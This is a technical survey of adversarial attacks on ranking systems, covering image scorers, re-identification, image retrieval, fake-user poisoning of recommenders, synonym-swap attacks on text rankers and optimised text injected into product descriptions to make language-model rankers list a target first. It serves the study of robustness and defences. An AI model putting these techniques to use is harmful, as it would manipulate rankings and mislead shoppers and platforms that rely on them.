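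Kendall correlation also gives more weight to pairs that are hard to control. Swapping the halves of a 232-image list, with a random order inside each half, lowers Spearman correlation to −0.75 but Kendall correlation only to −0.50. To lower it further, the attacker has to reverse pairs within each half, including many with nearly equal scores. The smooth sign is least accurate for those pairs, and a small error in the second stage is enough to undo the reversal. Even when the targets came from the Spearman objective, the second stage fell short of the targets' Kendall correlation by up to 0.4 on the three models other than DBCNN, and by less than 0.1 on DBCNN.

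Zhou and colleagues' query-based Order Attack avoids the approximation by computing an exact Kendall-type score for each trial image. That works for five or ten candidates, but a list of 232 images has 26,796 pairs to compare.

### Attacks without soft ranks

An attacker can swap the halves of a list without soft ranks, by lowering every high score and raising every low one. *Beyond Score Changes* doesn't test this simpler attack with the same PGD steps and pixel limit, so its results don't show how much the soft ranks add.

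Other work suggests that attacking scores individually can greatly change the ranking of a whole list. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) describes an attack whose loss concerns one image's score at a time. Without access to gradients, it lowered the Spearman correlation of a scorer called UNIQUE from 0.80 to −0.41 on one dataset and from 0.77 to −0.31 on another. On a third, the correlation fell from 0.97 to only 0.01, so results depend heavily on the images.

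*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler rule to attack a model whose gradients the attacker can't see. If the target model gives an image more than 50 points, the attack pushes the score down, and otherwise it pushes the score up. It takes the direction for each pixel from three substitute models, averaging their gradients over ten noisy copies of the image. This smooths the models rather than the ranks, and is meant to remove details that the target doesn't share. Each image then gets a single step of 0.03.

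On the CLIVE photographs, the Spearman correlation between scores before and after this attack was 0.68 for HyperIQA, 0.56 for DBCNN, 0.50 for LinearityIQA and 0.83 for LIQE. Those values are far from a reversal, but the perceptual attack was much weaker when Liu and colleagues transferred it, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. With access to DBCNN's gradients, the perceptual attack had lowered that model's correlation with human ratings to −0.06. Liu and colleagues didn't test the two-stage Spearman attack, so its negative correlations apply only to attackers with access to the model.

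A limited literature search found no study that runs several soft-rank operators in the same attack, and no attack from 2025 or 2026 that lowers a ranking measure through soft ranks. Yang and colleagues chose the projection partly because they considered SoftRank and trained sorters slow. But with only 232 scores, sigmoid ranks would take very little time to compute, so they could easily be compared with the projection.

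### One pattern against average precision

When each image has its own perturbation, the ranking loss only sets a direction and a target for each score. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Each pixel of the pattern affects every query, so the loss also sets which queries count more in the trade-off between them.

Ding and colleagues train such a pattern to attack person re-identification, which matches photographs of the same person, by minimising their soft-histogram version of average precision. They train on 800 photographs in batches of 32, using each photograph in a batch in turn as the query and ranking the rest. At test time they add the pattern only to the query, because an attacker usually can't alter the stored photographs. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

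The comparison attack uses a classification loss, which pushes each query towards the identity that the network considers least likely. Both attacks used gradients from a ResNet50 network trained on DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance photographs. These are the relative drops in mean average precision, in per cent, when Ding and colleagues applied the patterns to that network and to four others:

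| Network under attack | Classification loss | Average-precision loss | Average-precision loss with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (source) | 84.4 | 98.5 | 92.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 29.8 | 33.6 | 76.0 |
| VGG16 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 81.5 |
| SENet154 | 30.5 | 21.9 | 71.3 |
| ShuffleNet | 31.0 | 30.3 | 71.7 |

On the source network, the average-precision loss reduced mean average precision from 75.9% to 1.15%, so correct matches almost disappeared from the top of the list. The pattern evidently worked on the full collection even though it was trained on batches of 32.

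The advantage mostly disappeared on other networks. Averaged over the four transfers in the table, the drop was about 32% with the classification loss and 34% with the average-precision loss. The average-precision loss did clearly worse on SENet154.

ResNet50 is atypical, though. Ding and colleagues also trained patterns on each of the other four networks, for a total of 20 transfers between different networks. The average-precision loss transferred better than a classification loss in 14 of them on DukeMTMC and in 18 on a second dataset, Market-1501. Four of the six exceptions on DukeMTMC came from patterns trained on ShuffleNet, which transferred badly with either loss. Most of the drops after transfer were still much smaller than those on the source network.

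### What the regulariser changes

The last column of the table adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels in the perturbed image $q'$:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{AP}}+\lambda\sum_i\Big[(\partial_x q')_i^2+(\partial_y q')_i^2\Big],$$

where $\partial_x$ and $\partial_y$ are the differences between neighbours across and down the image. The penalty makes fine-grained noise expensive. It contains nothing about the network, so it discourages patterns that rely on one network's particular response to such noise. The resulting patterns are smoother and show a silhouette like a human body in the centre.

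On ResNet50 itself, the regulariser reduced the drop by about six points, but it more than doubled the average drop on the other networks, from 34% to 75%, and helped in 19 of the 20 transfers on DukeMTMC. The improvement was even larger when both the network and the training data differed. A pattern trained with ResNet50 on a third dataset, MSMT17, reduced SENet154's mean average precision on DukeMTMC by 10.8% without the regulariser and by 79.3% with it.

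The form of the penalty also affects how well the attack transfers. In a test with a tighter limit of 6 brightness steps, the drop after transfer was 13.5% without a penalty, 33.3% with the best setting for absolute differences and 47.0% with squared differences. Ding and colleagues suspect that penalizing absolute differences allows a few sharp peaks, which transfer poorly.

Ding and colleagues didn't combine the regulariser with the classification loss, so it's unclear how much the average-precision loss contributes once the pattern is smooth. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024), which retested the attack, also attributes the attack's transfer to the regulariser.

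A later retest is another reason to doubt that the loss is decisive. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) trained several attacks on one network and tested them on eight others, with a limit of 8 brightness steps. The attack by Ding and colleagues reduced mean average precision by 69.4%. A newer attack reduced it by 89.4%, although its loss contains no ranking measure. That loss is a hinge on three images that pushes the features of the perturbed photograph away from those of the original and towards those of a very different person. The newer attack applies the hinge to features from the substitute network and to descriptions of clothes, hair, shoes and bags derived from a vision-language model.

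Most of the improvement came from the descriptions. In a harder test, with a network and dataset that both differed from those in training, the hinge on the substitute's features alone gave a drop of 40.3%, less than the 48.1% of the average-precision attack. Adding the descriptions raised it to 72.4%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the newer attack generates a separate perturbation for each image, while the older one uses a single pattern.

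### How much a whole-list loss adds to a pairwise one

*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) more directly compares three losses for training universal perturbations against systems that search for photographs of landmarks. The first loss is designed to change a classifier's label for the image. The second is a pairwise hinge that makes the nearest group of images appear further from the query than the farthest group. The third takes the reversed order of the groups as the ideal list and uses the LambdaRank gradient for NDCG, which needs no soft ranks.

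The six systems combine three networks with two ways of pooling image features, called MAC and GeM. The figures are average drops in per cent, over mean average precision and precision at 10 on four test sets:

| System | Classification | Pairwise | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.5 | 44.4 | 48.3 |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.5 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| VGG, MAC | 61.8 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| VGG, GeM | 57.6 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
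| ResNet, MAC | 31.3 | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| ResNet, GeM | 23.8 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

The whole-list loss was best on every system, but it beat the pairwise loss by only 1 to 4 points, while switching from classification to pairwise comparisons gained 5 to 43 points. An attacker who already uses a pairwise loss can therefore expect a modest benefit from a ranking measure, at least with this gradient.

Choices unrelated to ranking mattered more. Retrieval systems accept images of many sizes, so Li and colleagues randomly resized both the image and the pattern during training. On the AlexNet system with GeM pooling, the drop was 56.9% with random resizing, compared with 16.9% at a fixed size of 362 pixels and 24.7% at 1,024 pixels.

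These patterns, too, transferred poorly between networks. The drops ranged from 35% to 68% when only the pooling method differed, but from 8% to 24% between different networks. An attacker who knows the target's architecture but not its parameters can do better by training a substitute model on the rankings the target returns. Whole-list patterns made with such substitutes caused drops of 39.7% on the AlexNet system with GeM pooling and 44.7% on the corresponding VGG system, compared with 33.0% and 28.9% for patterns from networks with the same architecture but only general ImageNet training.

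Li and colleagues also submitted 100 perturbed photographs to Google Images. On average, 62.85% of the results for the original photograph were missing from the results for the perturbed one. They don't report how many results go missing after a harmless change such as recompression, so it is unknown how much of the loss the attack caused.

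## Attacks through fake ratings and through text

Rounding an attacked photograph to the 256 levels of an image file changes each pixel very little, so an attacker can optimise first and round afterwards. Ratings and text are harder to round. A shopper either clicks on a product or doesn't, a star rating is a whole number, and a word can only be replaced by another whole word. An attacker who works through ratings or text therefore faces two obstacles, because the ranking has no gradient and the input can't be changed in the small steps that following a gradient requires.

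A surrogate loss removes only the first obstacle. For the second, the attacker can use a relaxation, which means treating the input as continuous, following the gradient, and converting the result to the nearest allowed input. The attacker can also search by trying allowed inputs and keeping whatever works. Most of the attacks below combine relaxation and search.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

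A recommender learns from its users' ratings or clicks, so an attacker can influence it by registering fake users, which is a form of data poisoning. Early attackers followed fixed recipes, such as rating the target item highly along with some random or popular items. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, note that these recipes were predictable enough for defenders to detect. Later attackers optimise the fake ratings, which leads to two nested problems:

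$$\min_{F}\ L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^{*}(F)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(F)=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,R\cup F).$$

Here $R$ holds the real ratings, $F$ the fake ones and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training on all the ratings. The outer problem is to choose the fake ratings so that the retrained model puts the target item in as many real users' top-k lists as possible. Each fake user can rate only a limited number of other items, called filler items, because an account with thousands of ratings would look suspicious. Trying every combination of filler items is impossible, because 60 fake users who each pick 38 of 3,232 films can do so in more than $10^{5000}$ ways.

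A small example shows why the fillers matter. Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which gives every user and item a vector and predicts a rating by multiplying the two. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the target item has one real rating of 1, from a user whose number is 1. With a regularisation strength of 1, training sets the item's number to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The item's predicted rating for a real user whose number is 2 is then 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

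Now a fake user gives the target item a rating of 5. If the fillers result in a number of 2 for this fake user, the target's number rises to (1 + 10)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1.83 and the real user's predicted rating rises to 3.67. If they result in a number of 0.5, the predicted rating rises only to 3.11. If the last item on the real user's list has a predicted rating of 3.5, only the first set of fillers gets the target onto the list.

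### Three smooth versions of the hit ratio

The hit ratio, the share of users whose list contains the target, is as flat as any other measure built from ranks. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, replace it with a sum of sigmoids. With $\hat r_{ui}$ for user $u$'s predicted rating of item $i$, $t$ for the target and $\Gamma_u$ for the user's top-N list, their loss is

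$$\sum_u\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut}}{b}\right).$$

This is the pairwise soft rank with the comparisons limited to items on the list, and the width $b$ is its temperature. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, use a hinge on the last item of the list instead:

$$\sum_u\max\Big(\min_{i\in\Gamma_u}\log\hat r_{ui}-\log\hat r_{ut},\;-\kappa\Big).$$

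With their setting of $\kappa=1$, the loss keeps raising the target's score until it is about 2.7 times that of the last item, which leaves some room for error when the model changes. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third loss, $-\log p_{ut}$, where $p_{ut}$ is the target's share after a softmax over all items. An item at rank $r$ has a share of at most $1/r$, because $r-1$ other items have shares at least as large, so the loss is at least $\log r$. A loss below $\log 21$, or about 3.04, therefore guarantees the target a place in the top 20.

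In the running example, suppose A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 for one user, and an attacker wants C in the top 2:

| Loss | Value | Slope with respect to C's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids, $b=0.01$ | 2.00 | −0.0045 |
| Logarithmic hinge | 0.105 | −1.11 |
| Softmax | 1.63 | −0.80 |

Fang and colleagues use a width of 0.01 for the sigmoid loss. At that width, the slope of the loss is nearly zero even though C is only 0.1 behind B. The loss therefore concentrates on users for whom the target is almost on the list already. The other two losses also give weight to users for whom the target is too far from the list to reach it, which may waste part of a small budget of fake ratings.

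### From real numbers back to ratings

Fang and colleagues create one fake user at a time. They let each rating be any real number between 0 and the maximum, and add a penalty that keeps most ratings small. After optimising the ratings with gradients, they use the values only to choose the filler items, taking the 20 with the largest values. The fake user gives the target the maximum rating, and each filler a random rating drawn using the mean and variance of that item's real ratings.

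To follow the gradient, an attacker needs to know how the retrained model would respond to a changed rating. Retraining after every step would be slow, so Fang and colleagues differentiate the conditions that a trained model satisfies. In the one-number example, their formula gives the change in an item's number per rating point as 2/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. But the formula holds every user's vector fixed, including the fake user's, so it omits the effect that separated the two sets of fillers above. It captures only how a rating changes the filler's own score, and that change matters only when the filler competes with the target for a place on someone's list.

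Huang and colleagues attack a neural recommender, where even this shortcut is impractical. They train a copy of the recommender, called a poison model, on its usual loss plus a small multiple of the attack loss, so that it both fits the data and recommends the target. For each new fake user, they use the poison model's top 30 recommendations as fillers. Each time an item becomes a filler, they multiply its later selection score by a constant below 1, so that other fake users rate different items. The gradient changes only the poison model's parameters, so there are no ratings to round.

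The method of Xie and colleagues works with clicks. After each gradient step, a hard top-k operation sets each fake user's highest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. As they write the update, each step starts from these zeros and ones, so with their step size of 1, a new item replaces a selected one only if the two items' gradients differ by more than 1.

### Hit ratios by share of fake users

The table gives the percentage of real users whose top 10 included the target item. Targets were chosen at random. The comparison attack for Amazon Music and Yelp also optimises its fake ratings, but to influence all predicted ratings rather than the top-N lists. In the comparison attack for MovieLens-100K (films) and Last.fm (music), the fake users rate the target and randomly chosen filler items.

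| Dataset and attack | No attack | 0.5% fake users | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Music, comparison | 0.17 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 57.3 |
| Amazon Music, hit-ratio loss | 0.17 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 41.7 | 60.2 |
| Yelp, comparison | 0.15 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 64.3 |
| Yelp, hit-ratio loss | 0.15 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 54.3 | 68.1 |
| MovieLens-100K, random fillers | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
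| MovieLens-100K, hit-ratio loss | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Last.fm, random fillers | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.16 |
| Last.fm, hit-ratio loss | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 2.43 |

The first four rows come from Fang and colleagues and the last four from Huang and colleagues. The large difference between the two groups probably comes more from the data than from the attacks. An item in the Amazon Music data has about six real ratings on average, so 88 fake users (1%) easily outnumber them. A film in MovieLens-100K has about 59, more than the 47 fake users added even at 5%.

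On Amazon Music and Yelp, the hit-ratio loss helps most when there are few fake users. With 0.3% fake users, the attack using it reached 5.4% of Amazon Music users, while the comparison attack reached 1.4%. With 5% fake users, the gap narrowed to three points.

The attack's success also depends on which users the loss covers. The figures above use the 400 real users whose ratings most affect the target's predictions. When Fang and colleagues applied the same loss to 400 random users, the attack reached only 1.4% of users at a budget of 0.3%, no better than the comparison attack. With all users, it reached 5.0%.

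Much of an attack's effect also comes from simply rating the target highly. On Last.fm, random fillers achieved most of the gain from the optimised attack. Huang and colleagues also tested fake users who didn't have to rate the target. Without that requirement, and with 5% fake users on MovieLens-100K, random fillers had no effect, and the optimised attack's reach fell from 1.51% of users to 0.64%. Optimised fillers matter more for obscure targets. For films with fewer than six ratings, the optimised attack reached 2.06% of users, compared with 0.25% for random fillers.

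### Newer recommender attacks

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly left the ranking loss alone and changed other parts of the attack. Xie and colleagues try to improve transfer from a substitute model to an unknown target. Their method, SharpAP, moves the trained substitute's parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most, and computes the gradient for the fake ratings there:

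$$\min_F\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^{*}(F)+\Delta\big).$$

The idea is that fake ratings that still work on the worst nearby model will also work on other types of model. This step was added to five existing gradient attacks with different objectives. The figures are the percentage of users who have at least one of five target items in their top 20, on MovieLens-1M with 1% fake users. WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model, is the substitute model. The other two models use different training losses, and LightGCN also uses a graph of users and items.

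| Attack | WRMF (substitute) | BPR | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 2.94 | 4.17 |
| Random fillers | 6.20 | 2.96 | 4.16 |
| Five gradient attacks | 7.41 to 7.71 | 3.07 to 3.44 | 4.84 to 5.39 |
| The same five with SharpAP | 7.80 to 8.08 | 4.21 to 4.48 | 6.04 to 6.63 |

The five objectives differed by at most 0.3 points on the substitute, and results for a single attack varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so the exact form of the loss made no measurable difference there. On BPR, SharpAP added about one point to every attack, more than the attacks gained without it.

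One of the five attacks, RevAdv, worked better after transfer in Xie and colleagues' tests on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places. It raised the hit ratio from 1.19% to 1.35% on the substitute and from 0.99% to 1.65% on LightGCN. This result doesn't fit well with their argument that ordinary attacks overfit to the substitute.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to need fewer fake accounts. On a platform with a million users, adding 1% fake users takes 10,000 accounts, and this attack is meant to work with 500 to 1,000. The attacker first looks for a "trigger" item that is easier to promote than the target, by running one round of optimisation for each candidate and picking the one whose attack loss falls the most. The fake users then interact with both items, so that the recommender learns to associate them, and the attacker optimises the remaining fillers for both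 at once.

With ten fake users (0.1%) added to a dataset of Amazon book ratings, this attack put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of users on WRMF, while a direct gradient attack did so for no users. All the percentages for this dataset are multiples of 0.095%, or one user in 1,050, so 1.14% appears to mean 12 users.

On MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio on WRMF was 6.2% with a single fake user (0.05%) and 5.8% without one. This increase could be chance, because the hit ratio without any attack was 5.4% in one set of runs and 5.8% in another. The results on books are more convincing. The gain there came from choosing which items to link, since both attacks optimise fake profiles by gradient.

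### Changing words with gradients from a substitute

In a text-ranking attack, the attacker edits a document so that it ranks higher for a query. *PRADA* first trains a substitute ranker from the target's returned lists and then edits the document in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of a pairwise hinge loss with respect to each word's embedding, and select the words with the largest gradients, up to 50 in a full document or 20 in a short passage.
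2. Move the embeddings of those words for three gradient steps, as if words were continuous. The result usually matches no real word.
3. For each selected word, find its synonyms and take the one closest to the moved embedding. Query the real ranker with the edited document, and keep the change only if the document's exact rank improves.

The first two steps use a surrogate loss and a relaxation. The third is a search that uses the hard rank on the real target, so an error in the substitute wastes one of the attacker's queries but can't make the document's rank worse.

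The test used web documents and passages from the MS MARCO collection that originally ranked between 11th and 100th, with 200 queries for each type. The attack raised the rank of 96.7% of documents and changed 4% of their words. Human judges thought 85% of the altered documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. Repeating the query's words raised the rank of 93.1% of documents, but judges recognised almost all of those as altered. On passages, repetition succeeded more often than the attack, raising the rank of 99.5% compared with 91.4%.

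*PRADA* also reports the success rate, in per cent, with parts of the attack removed:

| Version | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Random words selected in step 1 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| Random movement in step 2 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| Nearest words in step 3, without synonyms or rank checks | 39.6 | 47.8 |
| Random movement and nearest words | 5.8 | 10.6 |

On documents, moving the embeddings along the gradient adds 34 points without the search but only 2 points with it. The gradient indicates useful words, but the search can find most of them without it, by trying synonyms and checking the rank. The gradient helps more in choosing which words to replace, adding about 11 points on documents.

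The success measure favours the search because it counts a gain of even one place as a success. With up to 50 chances to improve, an attacker will often find at least one synonym that happens to raise the document. The gradient might appear to matter more if the comparison measured how many places the documents gained.

### Promoting a product in a language model's list

Some shopping and search systems give a language model a query and a list of products and ask it to write out a ranking. The output is text, so there may be no list of scores to feed into a soft rank. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, get around this with a simpler loss. Their attack, Rank Anything First, adds a short text to the target product's description and has two objectives:

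$$L_{\text{target}}=-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j\mid\text{input},\,y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1}),\qquad L_{\text{read}}=-\log p(x\mid\text{preceding text}).$$

The first objective is the cross-entropy loss for generating the target product's name, $y_1,\ldots,y_m$. A model that begins its answer with this name has ranked the product first. The loss doesn't distinguish second place from last. The second measures how natural the next token $x$ (a word or part of a word) is after the text so far.

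The attack builds the text one token at a time. It first uses the gradients of both objectives to shortlist 512 tokens from the model's vocabulary. It then computes the exact losses for every token on the shortlist and picks one at random, favouring tokens with low losses. Readability gets more weight when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, and the target's rank gets more weight when the probability is spread over many.

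Xing and colleagues tested texts of 30 tokens on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and shuffled the products before each trial. These are the target's average ranks:

| Model | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.20 | 2.54 | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5.33 | 3.82 | 2.36 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.13 | 4.03 | 3.57 |

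They compare these with an expected rank of 5.5 without an attack, the average position in a list of ten. A better baseline is their test on Llama with readability as the only objective, which gave an average rank of 5.81. Using only the target objective improved it to 5.01, and using both improved it to 3.69. The readability objective therefore makes the attack more effective as well as harder to notice. Xing and colleagues suspect that without this objective the shortlist changes too much from step to step for the search to converge.

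Rank Anything First compares its attack with StealthRank, an earlier attack that optimises a continuous relaxation of the added text and converts it to tokens at the end. In one example with a book, the converted text gave the target rank 7 at the start, rank 1 after 299 steps and rank 9 after 999, even though the continuous loss kept improving. An attacker can limit this problem by converting the text and checking the target's exact rank along the way. Rank Anything First avoids the conversion by working with real tokens throughout.

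The attack transferred well between the small models. Texts for cameras, optimised on Llama, gave average ranks between 3.3 and 3.9 on the other three. On OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, the average was 5.76, no better than the expected rank without an attack, so these results provide no evidence that the attack works on large commercial models.

### Trying 50 orders without a gradient

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, attack a language-model reranker by reordering its input. The reranker reads 25 candidates in sequence, and its scores depend partly on each candidate's position. The attacker submits the same candidates in up to 50 random orders and keeps the order that gives the target its best rank. The attack uses no loss or gradient and doesn't change the products. It requires control over the input list, which a client of a ranking service may have but an ordinary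 seller doesn't.

They measured how often this moves an irrelevant item into the top five when the item's average rank over the 50 orders is outside the top five. On MovieLens, with a fine-tuned Llama model of three billion parameters, it worked for 12% of 300 targets. With a reranker whose design removes the effect of input position, it worked for 0%, but that design also lowered NDCG at 10 from 0.829 to 0.784.

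A single random order succeeded for 2.3% of targets. If every target had that chance on every try, 50 tries would succeed for about 69%. The actual rate was 12%, which suggests that the attack works on a minority of targets that usually rank just outside the top five, while most targets fail in any order.

The attack was far more effective where the model had less information about the products. In tests of eight rerankers, its success rate reached 57% on Amazon books, and larger models were not consistently safer. Instructions to ignore the order, tried in five wordings, left the success rate on MovieLens at 12% or 13%.

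### The ranking loss and the cost of a trial

These attacks differ in how easily an attacker can test a change. In the text and candidate-order attacks, one query shows the exact rank, so an attacker can try dozens of inputs and keep the best. A smooth loss only helps the attacker decide which inputs to try first. This explains why moving the embeddings randomly weakened *PRADA* so little, and why random candidate orders can succeed without a loss function.

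Testing a set of fake ratings properly requires retraining a recommender, and on a live platform the attacker can't withdraw the ratings and try again. The attacker therefore has to rely more on the gradient and the loss, which is consistent with the advantage of the hit-ratio loss at small budgets. Even so, the attacker gains mainly by targeting the lists instead of all predicted ratings. The results of Xie and colleagues give no reason to expect much from further refining the smooth formula.

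The experiments don't show precisely how much of the effect comes from the loss and how much from the search, because they usually change both together. *PRADA* comes closest to separating them, but its version without the search also drops the restriction to synonyms. For *Rank Anything First*, a comparison with a random shortlist of 512 tokens, with losses still computed exactly, would measure what the gradient adds. For recommenders, the equivalent test would change only the loss and keep the method of choosing fillers and the number of retraining runs fixed.

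## Robustness tests and defences for ranking systems

Developers usually measure robustness by attacking their own system, so a weak attack can make the system look more robust than it is. An attack can be weak even with full access to the model's gradients, because its loss may reward changes that don't affect the ranking, or a hard sort inside the model may leave the loss without a useful slope. A single setting can also make an attack fail. In the attack on image-quality scorers, the first stage failed when the strength of the soft ranks was reduced from 1.0 to 0.2.

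### When the loss measures the wrong change

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows how a mismatched loss affects rankings of features. Many tools explain a model's prediction by listing the few input features that mattered most. Chen and colleagues define a feature's importance as the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to that feature, and list the k most important features. An attacker changes the input slightly so that this list changes but the prediction doesn't.

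Earlier tests maximised the squared distance between feature importances before and after the attack. Suppose four features have importances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, and the explanation lists the top two. Raising the first importance to 1.4 gives a squared distance of 0.25 and leaves the list unchanged. Swapping the second and third importances gives a squared distance of only 0.005 but replaces half the list. Maximising squared distance would therefore select the first change.

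The ranking attack of Chen and colleagues instead minimises the gaps between listed and unlisted features. With $a_i$ for the importance of feature $i$, $T$ for the top k features and $n$ for the number of features, its loss is

$$\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\notin T}(a_i-a_j)=(n-k)\sum_{i\in T}a_i-k\sum_{j\notin T}a_j.$$

They ran both attacks with PGD. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, the ranking attack pushed out 54.5% of an undefended model's top 50 features, while the squared-error attack pushed out 18.9%. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed in the list:

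| Dataset | Undefended, squared-error attack | Undefended, ranking attack | Curvature penalty, ranking attack | R2ET, ranking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD (brain networks) | 81.1 | 45.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| BP (brain networks) | 88.9 | 69.4 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 64.0 | 59.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 68.3 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Adult (tabular) | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
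| Bank (tabular) | 94.0 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 99.7 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 92.0 |

The choice of attack made a large difference on four datasets and almost none on Adult and CIFAR-10. It can also reverse a comparison between defences. On Adult, a model with a fast form of adversarial training kept more of its top features than the undefended model did under the squared-error attack (91.4%), but far fewer under the ranking attack (68.4%).

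*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss inconsistent if an attack can reach the loss's best value and still fail. More optimisation steps or restarts don't solve this problem.

### R2ET: wider gaps between features

The last column of the table shows the defence of Chen and colleagues, R2ET. It rests on a lower bound for the average gap between two features when the input moves by up to $\epsilon$:

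$$\text{average gap}\ \ge\ (a_i-a_j)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|,$$

where $H_i$ is the derivative of feature $i$'s importance with respect to the input. A gap is safe if it is wide, or if the two importances change slowly as the input changes. R2ET therefore adds two terms to the classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\notin T}(a_i-a_j)+\lambda_2\|H\|.$$

The first added term widens the gaps and the second penalises curvature. Without the curvature penalty, a model could widen every gap by doubling all its importances, but no pair would be harder to swap. The penalty discourages this because doubling the importances also doubles the curvature.

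On ADHD, R2ET reduced the number of top-50 features lost to the ranking attack from about 27 to 14. On MNIST, a curvature penalty alone did almost as well as R2ET. On Bank, R2ET did worse than no defence, but a version without the curvature penalty kept the whole list intact. *Robust Ranking Explanations*, a shorter workshop paper by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), suggests that wide gaps are enough when there are few features, and that penalising curvature then does harm because it narrows those gaps. On BP, the curvature penalty did best, but that model was also less accurate at its main task.

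R2ET widens the same sum of gaps that the ranking attack narrows, so the test favours R2ET. The attack also gives every pair the same weight, although the features closest to the cutoff are the easiest to swap. An attack that used a smooth top-k mask would concentrate on those features and might displace more features.

Even the ranking attack can lower its loss without changing the order. Most of the networks use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, so their class scores are piecewise linear in the input. With two classes, moving the input within one linear piece multiplies all the importances by the same factor. The attack can shrink every gap between importances by making the model more confident, but no feature changes rank until the input crosses into another piece.

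### When a hard operation hides the gradient

A defence masks gradients when it deprives attackers of useful gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

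A hard sort can mask gradients by accident. Suppose a shop replaces its model's scores with hard ranks and passes these to a second model that sets the final order. PGD then returns every photo unchanged. A tester might conclude that the shop is secure, even though the seller of C can still move it above B with the small change to two pixels described earlier.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation, which applies the straight-through method from training to an attack. In the shop example, the forward pass would use the exact ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the backward pass would use the slope of the sigmoid soft rank, so the second model's gradient could reach the photo.

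Keeping the hard step in the forward pass can make an attack more effective. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth approximation in both passes, their attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

### The k-winners-take-all defence

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) builds a defence from hard top-k selection. It replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. In the version with the best reported results, k is 10% of the layer's size.

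Suppose a layer outputs 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and keeps only the k = 2 largest values, setting the other to zero. The next layer multiplies the three positions by 1, 3 and −3 and adds the results, which gives 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0. If the third value rises to 1.01, it replaces the second and the sum drops to 2.0 − 3.03 = −1.03. Just before the jump, the derivative of the sum with respect to the third value was zero. A deep network contains many such selections, so tiny changes to an image make its output jump.

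Xiao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no smooth approximation of such a network, and that any approximation would accumulate errors from layer to layer. Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler attack, so they left whether a smooth approximation would work as an exercise for the reader. Smooth top-k masks such as LapSum are now obvious candidates for the backward pass.

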